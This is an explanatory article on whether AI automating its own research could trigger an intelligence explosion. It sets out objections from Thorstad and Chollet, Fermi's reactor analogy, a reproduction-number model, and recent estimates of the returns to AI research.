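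His most direct objection to that premise is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easily fooled fish near the surface are caught first and the remaining ones are deeper and shrewder. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States, and by the 2000s it produced less than one. He thinks replacing people with AI researchers doesn't help, because the problem is just as hard no matter who works on it.

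Moore's law is one of his examples. Between 1971 and 2014, the effort needed to keep chips improving at the same rate rose eighteenfold. The same record can also support Yudkowsky's argument, since he notes that chips improved much faster than the investment in them grew. At one doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip rose about three-million-fold over those years. If the researchers had been programs running on those chips, and had gained even a tiny fraction of that improvement, they could have supplied the eighteenfold increase themselves. The argument therefore depends on how much research ability they would have gained from each improvement in hardware.

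Thorstad separately objects to the assumption that an AI can turn better hardware into proportionately greater intelligence. He thinks better hardware adds very little. He cites work by Thompson and colleagues on chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, which found that performance in each field grew only linearly while computing power grew exponentially. If intelligence rose in proportion to hardware, he argues, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent in fifty years.

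Part of this evidence depends on the choice of scale, the same problem that Chalmers admitted. Chess and Go use Elo ratings, on which every extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. An AI could also improve more than its hardware. Yudkowsky compares Deep Blue, the chess computer of the 1990s, with the later program Deep Rybka 3, which was about 500 points stronger on roughly a fifth of the computing power. The difference came from better algorithms, and comparing only hardware with results leaves out such improvements.

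Thorstad's next objection concerns bottlenecks, like the human work that held back the hypothetical laboratory with automated coding. Even an AI that does nine-tenths of the work instantly makes the whole process at most ten times faster. The objection challenges both the proportionality premise and the claim that AI++ would come "soon". *Lossy self-improvement* applies the idea to current AI companies and predicts that models will become central to their own development, while friction keeps the overall trend closer to linear than exponential.

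Yudkowsky had already answered an objection of this kind by arguing that an intelligent agent looks for ways around an obstacle, whereas a pile of uranium can't respond to a rod that absorbs neutrons. The tenfold ceiling applies only while the slow part remains necessary, and a good researcher may find a method that doesn't use it. But as Thorstad insists, this has to work for every major bottleneck, and the bottlenecks include mines and factories.

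His remaining objection is that growth eventually runs into physical limits. The transistors in the best chips are already only about ten times as wide as an atom. Chalmers agrees that there are limits, but replies that human brains are probably nowhere near them. According to Yudkowsky, nerve signals travel at less than a millionth of the speed of light, so physics seems to allow much faster thinking. Physical limits refute the claim that growth continues for ever, but Chalmers's argument doesn't depend on that claim. They would refute the weaker version only if they took effect before AI++.

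Thorstad also criticises the supporters' evidence. Chalmers's Turing example is a single case from the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Chalmers also confuses intelligence with skill at design, since some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but couldn't have designed a computer. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a more detailed case in *Superintelligence* (2014), in which he supposed that AI systems would double in capability every eighteen months under constant design effort, roughly as Moore's law and software progress had suggested. Thorstad answers that the effort behind Moore's law was far from constant, and that transistor counts don't measure intelligence. These criticisms are convincing, and they leave the proportionality premise without good support, though they don't show it to be false.

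His conclusion is also narrower than the paper's title suggests. He grants that early-stage research often has constant or even increasing returns, and that falling returns may not be a serious obstacle to "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. His conclusion is therefore compatible with an acceleration that fades after a few years, which could still be dramatic. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could bring a century of technological progress in just a few years, which requires a large speed-up but not an endless one.

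### Chollet on intelligence and its environment

Chollet, the designer of the ARC tests, rejected the whole idea in a 2017 essay called "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky answered it passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, grew out of an organisation that Yudkowsky founded.)

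In Chollet's view, a brain is one component in a larger system that includes a body, tools and a culture. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive for more than a few days, and children who grow up in the wild never acquire language. Scientists depend on books, computers and other people, so making one brain more powerful achieves little, just as speeding up a conveyor belt doesn't increase a factory's output. He expects civilisation as a whole to create superhuman AI eventually, but says that this AI could not then build something greater than itself, "no more than any of us can". If most of the ability to design AI lies outside the designer's brain, greater intelligence adds less to that ability than the proportionality premise requires. *The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018) draws a related distinction between an individual's intelligence and "techne", the ability to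 solve problems with the help of technology.

Yudkowsky's best counterexample is Go. Human masters depend on knowledge of the game built up by generations of players, but AlphaGo Zero, which learned only by playing against itself, surpassed all of them in three days. He also mentions a chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of players who chose their moves together online. Large groups of people don't combine their brainpower very efficiently, so a single system may not need to match the total.

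Go is an unusually favourable case, however. The rules are exact, and the result is known as soon as each game ends. An AI researcher has to train and test new systems, which takes time and chips. Yudkowsky partly allows for this. He guesses that if researchers thought a thousand times faster but had only ordinary access to computers, progress might be fifty times faster, which is still an enormous acceleration despite the severe bottleneck.

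Chollet also denied that general intelligence exists, citing the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no method beats random guessing on average across all possible problems. If he were right, Chalmers could not compare one system's intelligence with another's. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson was annoyed to see the theorem used this way. As MIRI's reply explains, the theorem is irrelevant because "all possible problems" includes worlds without any patterns. A predictor built to do equally well in all of them would still give even odds on the next toss after a coin had landed heads a thousand times. A simple rule that learns from past tosses does far better in any world with regularities, including ours. Chollet's other evidence was that the AI systems of 2017 were extremely specialised, able to play Go or sort images but little else. That evidence is out of date, since a single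 model now writes software, solves research-level mathematics and learns unfamiliar games.

His argument from history has held up better. He wrote that self-improving systems are common: robots help manufacture better robots, and investors reinvest their profits. In practice, other parts of the system become bottlenecks, and progress is linear or levels off. In the AI Podcast interview *François Chollet*, he accepts that recursive self-improvement is real but repeats that improving one part of a system turns another part into the constraint. Like Thorstad's version, this argument challenges the proportionality premise.

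Yudkowsky replies that the world economy has grown exponentially because people keep finding ways around their bottlenecks. But he broadly agrees that recent scientific progress has been roughly linear, and blames human bureaucracies, a problem he wouldn't expect a single unified AI to have. Thorstad would blame the increasing difficulty of discovery, which would slow AI researchers down even if they escaped bureaucracy. The linear record alone can't show which explanation is right, or how much each contributes.

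### The size of the returns

Neither side can settle by logic whether machines designing machines leads to runaway growth. Good's reasoning gives a sequence of better and better machines, and Chalmers's premise would turn that sequence into an explosion only if the returns are large enough.

The argument depends on an elasticity, the percentage by which a designer's best design improves when the designer becomes 1 per cent more capable. If the elasticity is 1, a 10 per cent gain leads to another 10 per cent gain, and growth compounds. If it is one half, each gain is about half the last, and the total gain approaches 21 per cent. If it is above 1, each gain is larger than the last. Evidence that ideas are getting harder to find doesn't settle which case applies, because better AI researchers might still more than make up for the difficulty. Evidence that AI speeds up research doesn't settle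 it either, because the speed-up might shrink with each generation.

The physicist Enrico Fermi, who built the first nuclear reactor in 1942, calculated in advance that the reaction would become self-sustaining between the 56th and 57th layers of uranium. He could do this because he understood how neutrons behave in uranium. Yudkowsky doubts that anyone understands thinking machines well enough to make a comparable calculation.

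## The point at which improvement starts to amplify itself

Fermi's reactor at the University of Chicago was a pile of graphite and uranium bricks. On 2 December 1942, his team raised k, the average number of further fissions that each fission causes, by pulling a neutron-absorbing rod out of the pile in steps. At each step the radiation rose and then levelled off. At 3:25 pm, as Yudkowsky recounts, Fermi ordered the rod out another twelve inches and said, "The trace will climb and continue to climb. It will not level off." The radiation then doubled every two minutes, reaching about 16,000 times its starting level before Fermi shut the pile down 28 minutes later.

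The pile's k was then 1.0006. Yudkowsky's *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008) compares this figure with a k of 0.9994. The two piles are physically almost the same, but one neutron entering the weaker pile leads to about 1 + k + k² + ... neutrons in all, which adds up to 1/(1 − k), or roughly 1,700. Because this total is finite, the radiation levels off. At k = 1 the sum has no limit, and the reaction no longer needs neutrons from outside.

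This is the best reason to think that the threshold of self-improvement differs in kind from AGI. Nobody could find k by examining a single brick, because k depends on how many bricks there are, how they are stacked and where the rod is. Self-sustaining acceleration likewise depends on how strongly better AI feeds back into AI research, which a test of what one AI system can do doesn't measure.

Yudkowsky's *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* mentions an important difference between AI and uranium. The same fission can happen over and over, but a programmer can't apply the same improvement to the same line of code twice. Each improvement has to be new, and there is no common unit for counting discoveries. He thinks one could still ask what the average multiplication factor is if improvements triggered further improvements regularly enough.

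The comparison with a nuclear chain reaction is older than the debate about intelligence explosions. Turing (1950) compared minds to atomic piles, with ideas in place of neutrons. He wrote that most human minds are "subcritical", because an idea presented to one produces on average less than one idea in reply. A few are supercritical and may turn an idea into a whole theory. He asked whether a machine could be made supercritical too, but offered no convincing argument that it could. Turing applied the comparison to a single mind, whereas the later version applies it to a whole research process.

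A program that improves itself can also be subcritical. In the 1980s Douglas Lenat built EURISKO, which became champion of a war game without having played a human before. It worked with rules of thumb and could rewrite them, including the rules it used to rewrite the others. Few programs have had a more complete self-improvement loop, but EURISKO's improvements led to too few further improvements, and it stalled even though Lenat helped it weed out bad rules.

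### The reproduction number

A mathematical model published in August 2026 quantifies the comparison. It represents AI's capability as a number x, where 0 is today's level and 1 is the most the current approach to AI could ever reach. Three other quantities in the model determine whether improvements amplify themselves.

The gain, a, is how much a rise in capability could add to the productivity of AI research. The share of that gain that gets through the development pipeline to the next system is χ (chi). Some can be lost along the way, as when an AI proposes a good training method that nobody has time to test, or one that works in a small experiment but fails in a large one. The rate at which research gets harder as capability rises is σ (sigma).

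Suppose a is 4, so a rise of 0.01 in capability could make research 4 per cent more productive. If χ is 0.75, the gain is only 3 per cent. Suppose σ is 2, so the same rise also makes further progress 2 per cent harder.

Now follow the effects of one extra improvement of 0.01. It adds 3 per cent to research productivity. Since every further 0.01 of progress makes research 2 per cent harder, the extra productivity is enough for another 0.015 before the growing difficulty has used it up. That 0.015 pays for 0.0225 in the next round, then about 0.034. Each improvement is 1.5 times the size of the one that produced it. In general the ratio, called the reproduction number, is

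R = χa/σ.

If research got harder twice as fast, with σ at 4, the same improvement of 0.01 would lead to 0.0075, then 0.0056, and the effect would die away. At R = 1, each improvement produces another of the same size. As in the reactor, the boundary is at 1 because that is where the loop begins to replace what it uses up.

Suppose a second laboratory has the same AI and equally hard problems, but its slow review process lets only a quarter of the potential gain reach its next system. Its R is 0.5, compared with 1.5 at the first laboratory. Both systems would score the same on a test for AGI, but improvements would amplify themselves at the first laboratory and fade at the second.

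Ability still matters, since a more capable AI will probably raise a and may also raise χ by taking over the testing. But no particular level of ability is enough, because R also depends on how quickly the problems get harder. If they get harder quickly enough, R stays below 1 even with a brilliant AI researcher, while a mediocre one can push R above 1 if the problems get harder slowly.

Cunningham and colleagues reach a closely related condition using elasticities. In their loop, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps discover still better algorithms. They calculate the loop's strength by multiplying the elasticities along it, then adding the direct effect of existing algorithms on the discovery of new ones. Acceleration is self-sustaining if the total is above 1.

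For example, suppose 1 per cent better algorithms make AI 0.5 per cent more capable, and 1 per cent more capable AI speeds up discovery by 0.8 per cent. The loop's strength is then 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. If the direct effect is another 0.4, the total is 0.8. Each 1 per cent improvement in algorithms speeds up discovery by only 0.8 per cent, so the percentage growth rate falls. If the 0.8 for the effect of AI on discovery rose to 1.4, the total would be 1.1 and growth would accelerate. Neither sum has a term for how close the AI is to human ability. (Their rough estimate is that the real loop is still below the threshold.)

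### How amplification can end before AGI

In the August 2026 model, research gets harder as AI approaches the limit of the current approach, according to the formula σ = 2/(1 − x). At today's level σ is 2. Halfway to the limit it is 4, and near the limit it grows without bound. AGI is placed at x = 0.5 and superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, at x = 0.8. The table shows R for two values of χa, kept constant for simplicity:

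| Capability x | σ | R if χa = 3 | R if χa = 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (today) | 2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 1/3 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 (AGI) | 4 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| 2/3 | 6 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.8 (superintelligence) | 10 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

With χa = 3, improvements amplify themselves from the start but stop doing so at x = 1/3, before AGI. With χa = 6, the amplification continues through AGI and ends at x = 2/3, before superintelligence. The table shows that the two thresholds can come in either order, and that a system can rise above the critical threshold and later fall back below it. It can't show that amplification *will* end before AGI, because the values of χa and the positions of AGI and superintelligence are illustrative.

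The model's full simulations let χ rise with capability, from one half today towards 1. They also include a delay of half a year before an improvement affects research. Without any feedback from AI to research, the simulated AGI arrives after 24 years, a figure chosen to fit expert surveys that put AGI at around 2050. Only the gain a differs between the rows:

| Gain a | Where R is above 1 | Years to AGI | Years from AGI to superintelligence |
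| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Nowhere | 24.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.5 | Nowhere | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | From about x = 0.11 to 0.30 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | From the start to about 0.67 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | From the start to about 0.87 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

With a gain of 3, R peaks at about 1.06 and falls back below 1 well before AGI. Superintelligence still arrives about 71 years earlier than it would without feedback, partly because the capability gained during the amplifying phase remains after the phase ends. With a gain of 15, AGI and superintelligence both arrive during a single amplifying phase, less than half a year apart.

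In every row x stays below 1, the limit of the current approach, but a breakthrough such as a new model architecture can raise that limit. Suppose χa is 3 and AI has reached x = 0.5, where R is 0.75 and improvements are fading. If a breakthrough then raises the limit from 1 to 1.5, the remaining distance doubles, σ falls from 4 to 2, and R jumps back to 1.5. AI could therefore go through several separate periods of amplification, each ending when the easy gains from a new approach run out.

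Cunningham and colleagues also warn that acceleration now doesn't guarantee acceleration later, because elasticities can fall when people, data or chips become the bottleneck. R describes only what an improvement leads to under present conditions. Distinguishing a brief spurt from an explosion would require knowing how a, χ and σ change later.

### Fast progress is a poor sign of amplification

If a laboratory doubles its research effort by hiring people and buying chips, the model predicts that its progress will be twice as fast. But R stays the same, because a, χ and σ have not changed. Fast progress is therefore not sufficient for amplification.

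Feedback below the threshold can also speed up progress a great deal. With a gain of 0.5, R never gets above about 0.18, yet superintelligence comes 22 years earlier than without feedback. The sum used for the reactor shows how this is possible. If each improvement leads to 0.9 of another, every improvement people make results in ten, including the original. A company in that position could truthfully report that AI was responsible for nine-tenths of its progress, even though all of it still depended on people continuing to make the initial improvements.

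Fast progress isn't necessary either. A laboratory with few researchers could have an R of 1.2 and move slowly for years. Amplification is also weak near the boundary. In an epidemic, the corresponding figure is the number of new cases that each case causes. Champredon and Dushoff (2015) point out in *Intrinsic and realized generation intervals in infectious-disease transmission* that this number alone doesn't show how quickly the disease spreads. Working out the speed also requires the generation interval, the time between one person's infection and that of the person they infect. For AI, this is the generation time, how long an improvement takes to lead to a better AI that does research.

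The simplest formula connecting the three quantities appears in *Scenario-driven shifts in future Usutu and West Nile virus outbreak characteristics*, a 2026 paper on two mosquito-borne viruses. If every generation takes the same time T, and cases grow at a continuous rate r, then

R = e^(rT), so r = ln(R)/T.

The growth rate depends on the logarithm of R, so it is 0 when R is exactly 1 and close to 0 when R is slightly above or below 1. With a generation time of half a year, the effect of an extra improvement shrinks by about 10 per cent a year if R is 0.95. If R is 1.05, the effect grows by about 10 per cent a year and takes about seven years to double. People may therefore not notice when R passes 1.

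In the formula, the time each generation takes also limits how fast amplification can go. If R is 1.5 and each generation takes half a year, the effects of an improvement double in about ten months. If a generation takes one month, they double in about seven weeks. A laboratory that has to train a large model before it can benefit from an idea can't avoid this delay by having more ideas, although it may find some that need less training.

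Fermi's pile shows how much difference delay can make. About 0.6 per cent of its neutrons came from the later decay of fission products rather than from fission itself. Without these delayed neutrons k was only 0.9946, so the reaction could grow only as fast as they arrived, which is why it took two minutes to double. According to Yudkowsky, if the immediate neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, the radiation would have doubled every tenth of a second. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, on the companion website to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, puts the margin between a useful reactor and one that explodes at about 0.65 per cent.

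AI research also has fast and slow loops. An AI can make a piece of software faster in an afternoon and use it the same evening, but a new chip takes years to design and manufacture. If R rises above 1 only with the help of the slow loops, people will have time to see the acceleration building, but they may have very little time if the fast loops are enough on their own.

The average delay may also be easy to underestimate. Champredon and Dushoff explain that early in an outbreak, short generation intervals are more likely than long ones to have finished, so a simple average of the observed cases is too low. Anyone timing improvements at an AI company would face the same problem, because quick software fixes will have produced results before new chip designs have.

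### Several laboratories together

R can be below 1 in every laboratory but above 1 for all of them together. Suppose there are three laboratories, and an improvement of size 100 in any one leads to further improvements of size 60 in the same laboratory and 25 in each of the other two, which read its papers or hire its staff. Each laboratory alone has an R of 0.6. But if all three make an improvement of 100, each then gains 60 from its own and 50 from the other two, for a total of 110, so the group's R is 1.1. If the laboratories stopped learning from one another, the group's R would fall to 0.6.

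The simulations compare three arrangements of this kind. In the first, closed laboratories share little, and the leader starts with an R of exactly 1. In the second, laboratories that are all below 1 share a lot. The open group has 20 per cent less research effort than the closed one and a longer delay, yet it gets from AGI to superintelligence in 2.8 years, compared with 6.1 for the closed group. The third arrangement represents global competition between blocs, with 20 per cent more effort than the closed laboratories, moderate sharing and a one-year delay. It reaches AGI first, after 9 years, but takes about four and a half more to reach superintelligence. The exact figures mean little because the strength of every connection is invented. But the arithmetic is sound, and it means that a company could correctly measure its own loop as below 1 and still be part of a self-amplifying industry.

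In the model, a hardware shortage keeps capability from rising faster than the available chips and electricity allow, whatever R is. If there is eight times as much computing power as AGI needs when the software is ready, hardware never limits progress. With twice what AGI needs, the shortage begins between AGI and superintelligence, and with three-quarters, it delays both. In reality, a shortage would probably also lower R, because researchers need chips for the experiments that turn an AI's ideas into improvements.

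### Finding the real values

Nobody has yet tested the model against data. Existing figures on algorithmic progress and AI performance don't separate a, χ and σ from one another, so the simulations use values that produce clearly different outcomes. Researchers would need to measure how much of a change in research productivity came from better AI, how much of that gain reached the next system, and how much harder the next improvement had become.

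They would also have to agree on a scale for capability, a difficulty Chalmers admitted in his own argument. Steady doubling would put AI exactly at Cunningham and colleagues' boundary, but someone who counted the points gained each year would call it acceleration. The boundary at R = 1 is therefore exact only after somebody has chosen what to count, a problem Fermi didn't have because neutrons come in whole numbers.

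## Whether the returns to AI research are high enough

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones published an equation for research that gets harder as it succeeds. It explains why economic growth stayed roughly constant in the twentieth century while the number of researchers grew exponentially. Several groups have since applied it to AI because it expresses the threshold for self-amplifying improvement in terms of growth rates, which people can at least try to measure.

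### Jones's equation, with and without AI researchers

Let A stand for the efficiency of AI algorithms, so that if A doubles, developers need half as much computing power to train a system of a given ability. Let E stand for research effort, such as the number of researchers at work. In Jones's equation,

speed of improvement in A = δ × E^λ × A^(1−β).

The constant δ (delta) only sets the units. The exponent λ (lambda) allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. In practice some of them will try the same ideas, and if λ is 0.7, doubling their number makes progress only about 1.6 times as fast.

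The exponent β (beta) allows for diminishing returns. If β were 0, a fixed team would improve its algorithms by the same percentage every year. If β is 0.5, the team's percentage growth rate halves each time A quadruples. A company can keep growth steady by hiring if λ times the growth rate of effort equals β times the growth rate of A. The ratio λ/β, which economists call the return to research, then equals the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of effort, so it can be calculated without measuring λ and β separately. If algorithms double in efficiency every year while the number of researchers doubles every two years, the return is 2.

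Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and that running AI gets cheaper in step with training it. When the algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so E grows in proportion to A. The speed of improvement is then proportional to

A^λ × A^(1−β) = A^(1+λ−β).

At an exponent of 1, A grows by a constant percentage, and above 1 the percentage itself rises. The exponent exceeds 1 when λ is larger than β, or equivalently when the return to research is above 1. With λ at 0.7 and β at 0.5, a fixed human team has an exponent of 0.5, so percentage growth slows, while AI researchers raise the exponent to 1.2. If more duplication lowered λ to 0.4, the exponent would be 0.9 and growth would slow even with AI researchers. Growth can therefore accelerate even when ideas are getting harder to find and researchers get in one another's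 way.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate this in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought. In their example, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers double efficiency, which doubles the number of AI researchers. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the doublings need 2, 6 and 18 papers and take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, so progress slows. If each takes only one and a half times as many, they need 2, 3 and 4.5 papers and take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, so progress accelerates. The threshold between slowing and accelerating is where each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the last.

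Progress below the threshold could still be very fast. Suppose AI software takes a month to double the first time. With a return of 0.7, each later doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the one before, yet the software improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year. With a return of 3, the next three doublings take 19 days, 12 days and 7.6 days.

### What past research suggests

Eth and Davidson collected estimates of the return to research in several kinds of software, most of them from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI:

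| Field | Estimated return |
| --- | --- |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming, a method for planning and scheduling | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 (0.8 to 2.4) |
| Learning from less data by trial and error | 1.6 |
| Programs that solve logical constraints | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 |

The last figure is the roughest. It is the median improvement in algorithms, 28 per cent a year, divided by the growth in American programming jobs and computer science degrees, about 7 per cent a year.

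For AI software, Eth and Davidson's best guess is a return between 1 and 4. This relies partly on their judgement about two effects that nobody has measured well. Techniques such as better prompting multiply the gains from better training, and AI acquires new abilities as well as becoming cheaper. They think either effect could as much as double the return. They then lower the range to between 0.5 and 2, because past progress happened while computing power was growing quickly, and an explosion driven only by software wouldn't have that help. The threshold of 1 is double the bottom of this final range and half the top.

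Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, doubt that the data can support much more than this. Their own estimates of the return for image recognition, reinforcement learning and language models are mostly above 1 but very uncertain. They measure research effort partly by counting published papers, but a count of papers about language misses ideas from other fields, such as "residual connections", which came to language models from image recognition. Measuring only the effort inside AI companies misses academic research, which has probably grown more slowly, so including it would raise the estimated return.

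They also doubt the equation itself. Jones designed it for an economy in which research effort grows by a few per cent a year, whereas an intelligence explosion would multiply that effort by orders of magnitude within a few years. The equation puts no limit on how much research can happen in parallel. It implies that a large enough workforce could make any amount of progress in five minutes, even though researchers have to wait for experiments to finish.

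AI researchers may also duplicate one another's work more than people do, which would make estimates based on human research too high. *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that adding more agents and computing power will bring more loss and repetition. An experiment by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, gives this some support, although its results for AI agents come from a single run. The agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents found the first improvements cheaply, but their results roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars. Human work cost around $2,500 for each 1 per cent of speed-up, and its returns fell much more slowly.

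### The strength of the loop today

Eth and Davidson ask what would happen after AI had taken over all the research. Cunningham and colleagues try to measure the feedback loop while people still do much of the work. They multiply the elasticities along each feedback path, add the products and check whether the total exceeds 1. In Jones's notation, the direct path has a strength of 1 − β. The path through AI has three links: better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more effort speeds up discovery.

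Delays aside, the total strength of the two paths is above 1 exactly when the reproduction number is. When algorithms improve by 1 per cent, the growing difficulty of research lowers their growth rate by the amount that the direct path falls short of 1. The strength of the AI path divided by this shortfall is the reproduction number, which gives the size of the next improvement that each improvement leads to. In the earlier example, both paths had a strength of 0.4, so the shortfall is 0.6 and an improvement of 1 per cent leads to another of 0.67 per cent. If the AI path strengthens to 0.7, the next improvement is 1.17 per cent.

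A fuller version of the model includes economic feedback, in which better AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which make AI better still. Cunningham and colleagues leave this feedback out of their calibration, mainly for simplicity and because the larger economic loops are slower. Including it would raise the total, and could raise it above 1 even if better algorithms alone could not. The calibration therefore tests only whether progress would accelerate with fixed amounts of computing power and data.

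The calibration multiplies three numbers. It sets the first, the return to research, at 1 because algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year while research staff and computing power for experiments have also grown about threefold.

The second number relates algorithms to ability. Cunningham and colleagues measure ability by the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Across existing models, multiplying training compute by about 2.7 (the constant e) adds about 6.5 points to the index. One point therefore takes about 15 per cent more compute, or algorithms about 15 per cent more efficient. If the return to research is 1, keeping up the pace after such an improvement takes 15 per cent more research effort, so the loop sustains itself only if one more index point makes AI research at least 15 per cent more productive.

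The remaining number is the actual gain in research productivity per point. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. In a later survey, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point. The threshold requires 15 per cent, so the loop strength is about 0.6. To reach the threshold, the same 16 points would have had to make research nearly twelve times as productive.

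Replacing one input at a time with another plausible value changes the answer a lot:

| Change to the calibration | Loop strength |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.6 |
| Algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold | 1.2 |
| Staff are twice as productive instead of four times | 0.3 |
| The fourfold gain applies only to human labour, a third of research spending | 0.2 |

The tenfold figure is one of several published estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list, and it alone would put the loop above the threshold. The other changes are at least as reasonable. Cunningham and colleagues think the reported fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and they note that research needs more than labour. The survey was also about Claude Mythos Preview, while the index points come from a different model.

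The 9 per cent is also an average over more than a year, and the authors think the true figure is rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Suppose the first eight of the 16 points made research 1.2 times as productive, and the last eight brought the rest of the fourfold gain. Each of the last eight would then have raised productivity by about 15 per cent, which is right at the threshold. So the result is decent evidence that the loop was too weak over the whole period, but much weaker evidence that it was too weak in the latest part.

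### More tasks and cheaper work

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects to treating research effort as a single quantity. If it were, enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of the original GPT models. Tadepalli instead divides research into many different tasks, all of which have to get done. In his model, AI can improve by becoming able to do more of the tasks (capability) or by doing more work per unit of computing power on those it can already do (efficiency).

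An explosion requires both. If AI does 90 per cent of the tasks at almost no cost, the remaining human work is the kind of bottleneck Thorstad described, and research becomes at most ten times as fast. That assumes the tasks must be done in fixed proportions. If extra work on one task can partly replace work on another, to the degree Tadepalli assumes, research can become at most about 370 times as fast. In either case, only better capability can raise the limit.

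Better capability without better efficiency fails for a different reason. If AI learns to do the remaining tasks but needs just as much computation to run, the same chips supply the same amount of AI labour, now spread over more tasks, while ideas get harder to find. Efficiency gains would let those chips run more AI researchers.

Each kind of improvement has its own return, and both returns must exceed 1. Tadepalli estimates the return for efficiency by dividing the logarithm of yearly growth in AI efficiency (about 2.5-fold) by the logarithm of yearly growth in AI company staff (about 2.4-fold), which gives 1.07.

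Nobody has a full list of AI research tasks, so the effect of capability takes more steps to estimate. Tadepalli starts with METR's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that AI completes in half of its attempts. Since 2023 it has doubled about every 131 days, and he attributes 46 per cent of that growth to better software rather than more training compute. From timed human work on METR's tasks, he estimates that each doubling automates about 60 per cent of the work still left to people. He calculates that the limit human work places on research therefore rises 3.45 times as fast as the research staff grows.

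He varied all the inputs within ranges based on published evidence, in 200,000 simulations:

| | Main estimate | 95% interval | Simulations above 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Return on capability | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Return on efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Both returns (an explosion) | | | 49% |

Tadepalli warns against reading the 49 per cent as the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose and he thinks such noisy data can't support a precise probability. He has more confidence in the finding that efficiency is the more likely obstacle, since it has the lower return in 80 per cent of the simulations.

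The capability estimate is high but poorly supported. Its figure for the share of work in long tasks is based on only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. Fitting the same curve to all tasks longer than one hour would lower the return from 3.45 to about 1.4. There is also no direct estimate of how far one research task can substitute for another, so the calculation uses a value from a model of how AI automates the economy.

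The efficiency figure is even more sensitive to the choice of data. The falling price of running openly available models suggests that AI becomes 3.2 times as efficient each year. Using only this figure would give a return of about 1.4. Another study found only a 2.6-fold gain from 2012 to 2023, after excluding improvements that depend on larger amounts of training compute. Using only that result would give a return of 0.1. Tadepalli gives the price data half the weight and divides the other half equally among three studies of training, including the one that found the 2.6-fold gain. With different weights, the main estimate could easily fall below 1. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than learning all the other inputs together.

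### Why the estimates differ

Cunningham and colleagues' return to research of 1 and Tadepalli's efficiency return of 1.07 measure nearly the same thing, how quickly algorithms improve relative to the effort put into them. The important difference is in how much an improvement in algorithms then raises research effort. According to Cunningham and colleagues' figures, a 1 per cent improvement has recently raised it by slightly under 0.6 per cent. In Tadepalli's long-run condition, the same improvement raises it by a full 1 per cent if efficiency is the obstacle, because AI by then supplies almost all the labour, so a 1 per cent gain means 1 per cent more AI researchers.

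Both could therefore be right. Cunningham and colleagues describe laboratories in which people still do much of the research, and Tadepalli describes where the process leads if the trends continue. The loop could be too weak in 2026 and become strong enough later because AI does more of the research.

Cunningham and colleagues make fewer assumptions about how research works, but they depend on staff accurately judging how much AI helps them. Tadepalli uses measured trends instead, but has to assume, for example, that AI can do all tasks shorter than its time horizon and none that are longer.

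Tadepalli counts only staff as research effort, while Cunningham and colleagues also include the computing power used for experiments, which has grown faster. Including it in Tadepalli's calculation would lower the efficiency return from 1.07 to 0.8. He leaves experimental computing out of the model and describes it as one of the biggest potential obstacles to an explosion.

### Computing power for experiments

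A million AI researchers may have plenty of ideas but too few chips to test them. If a laboratory can run 100 experiments a month and already has 100 good ideas to test in that time, adding researchers doesn't help unless they can learn more from each experiment.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what this means for Jones's equation. If labour can easily replace computing power, the condition is still that λ exceeds β. If it can't, a fixed number of chips limits research effort however many AI researchers there are. Acceleration would then require a negative β, meaning that ideas get easier to find as research advances. In that case a fixed team of people could have caused an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

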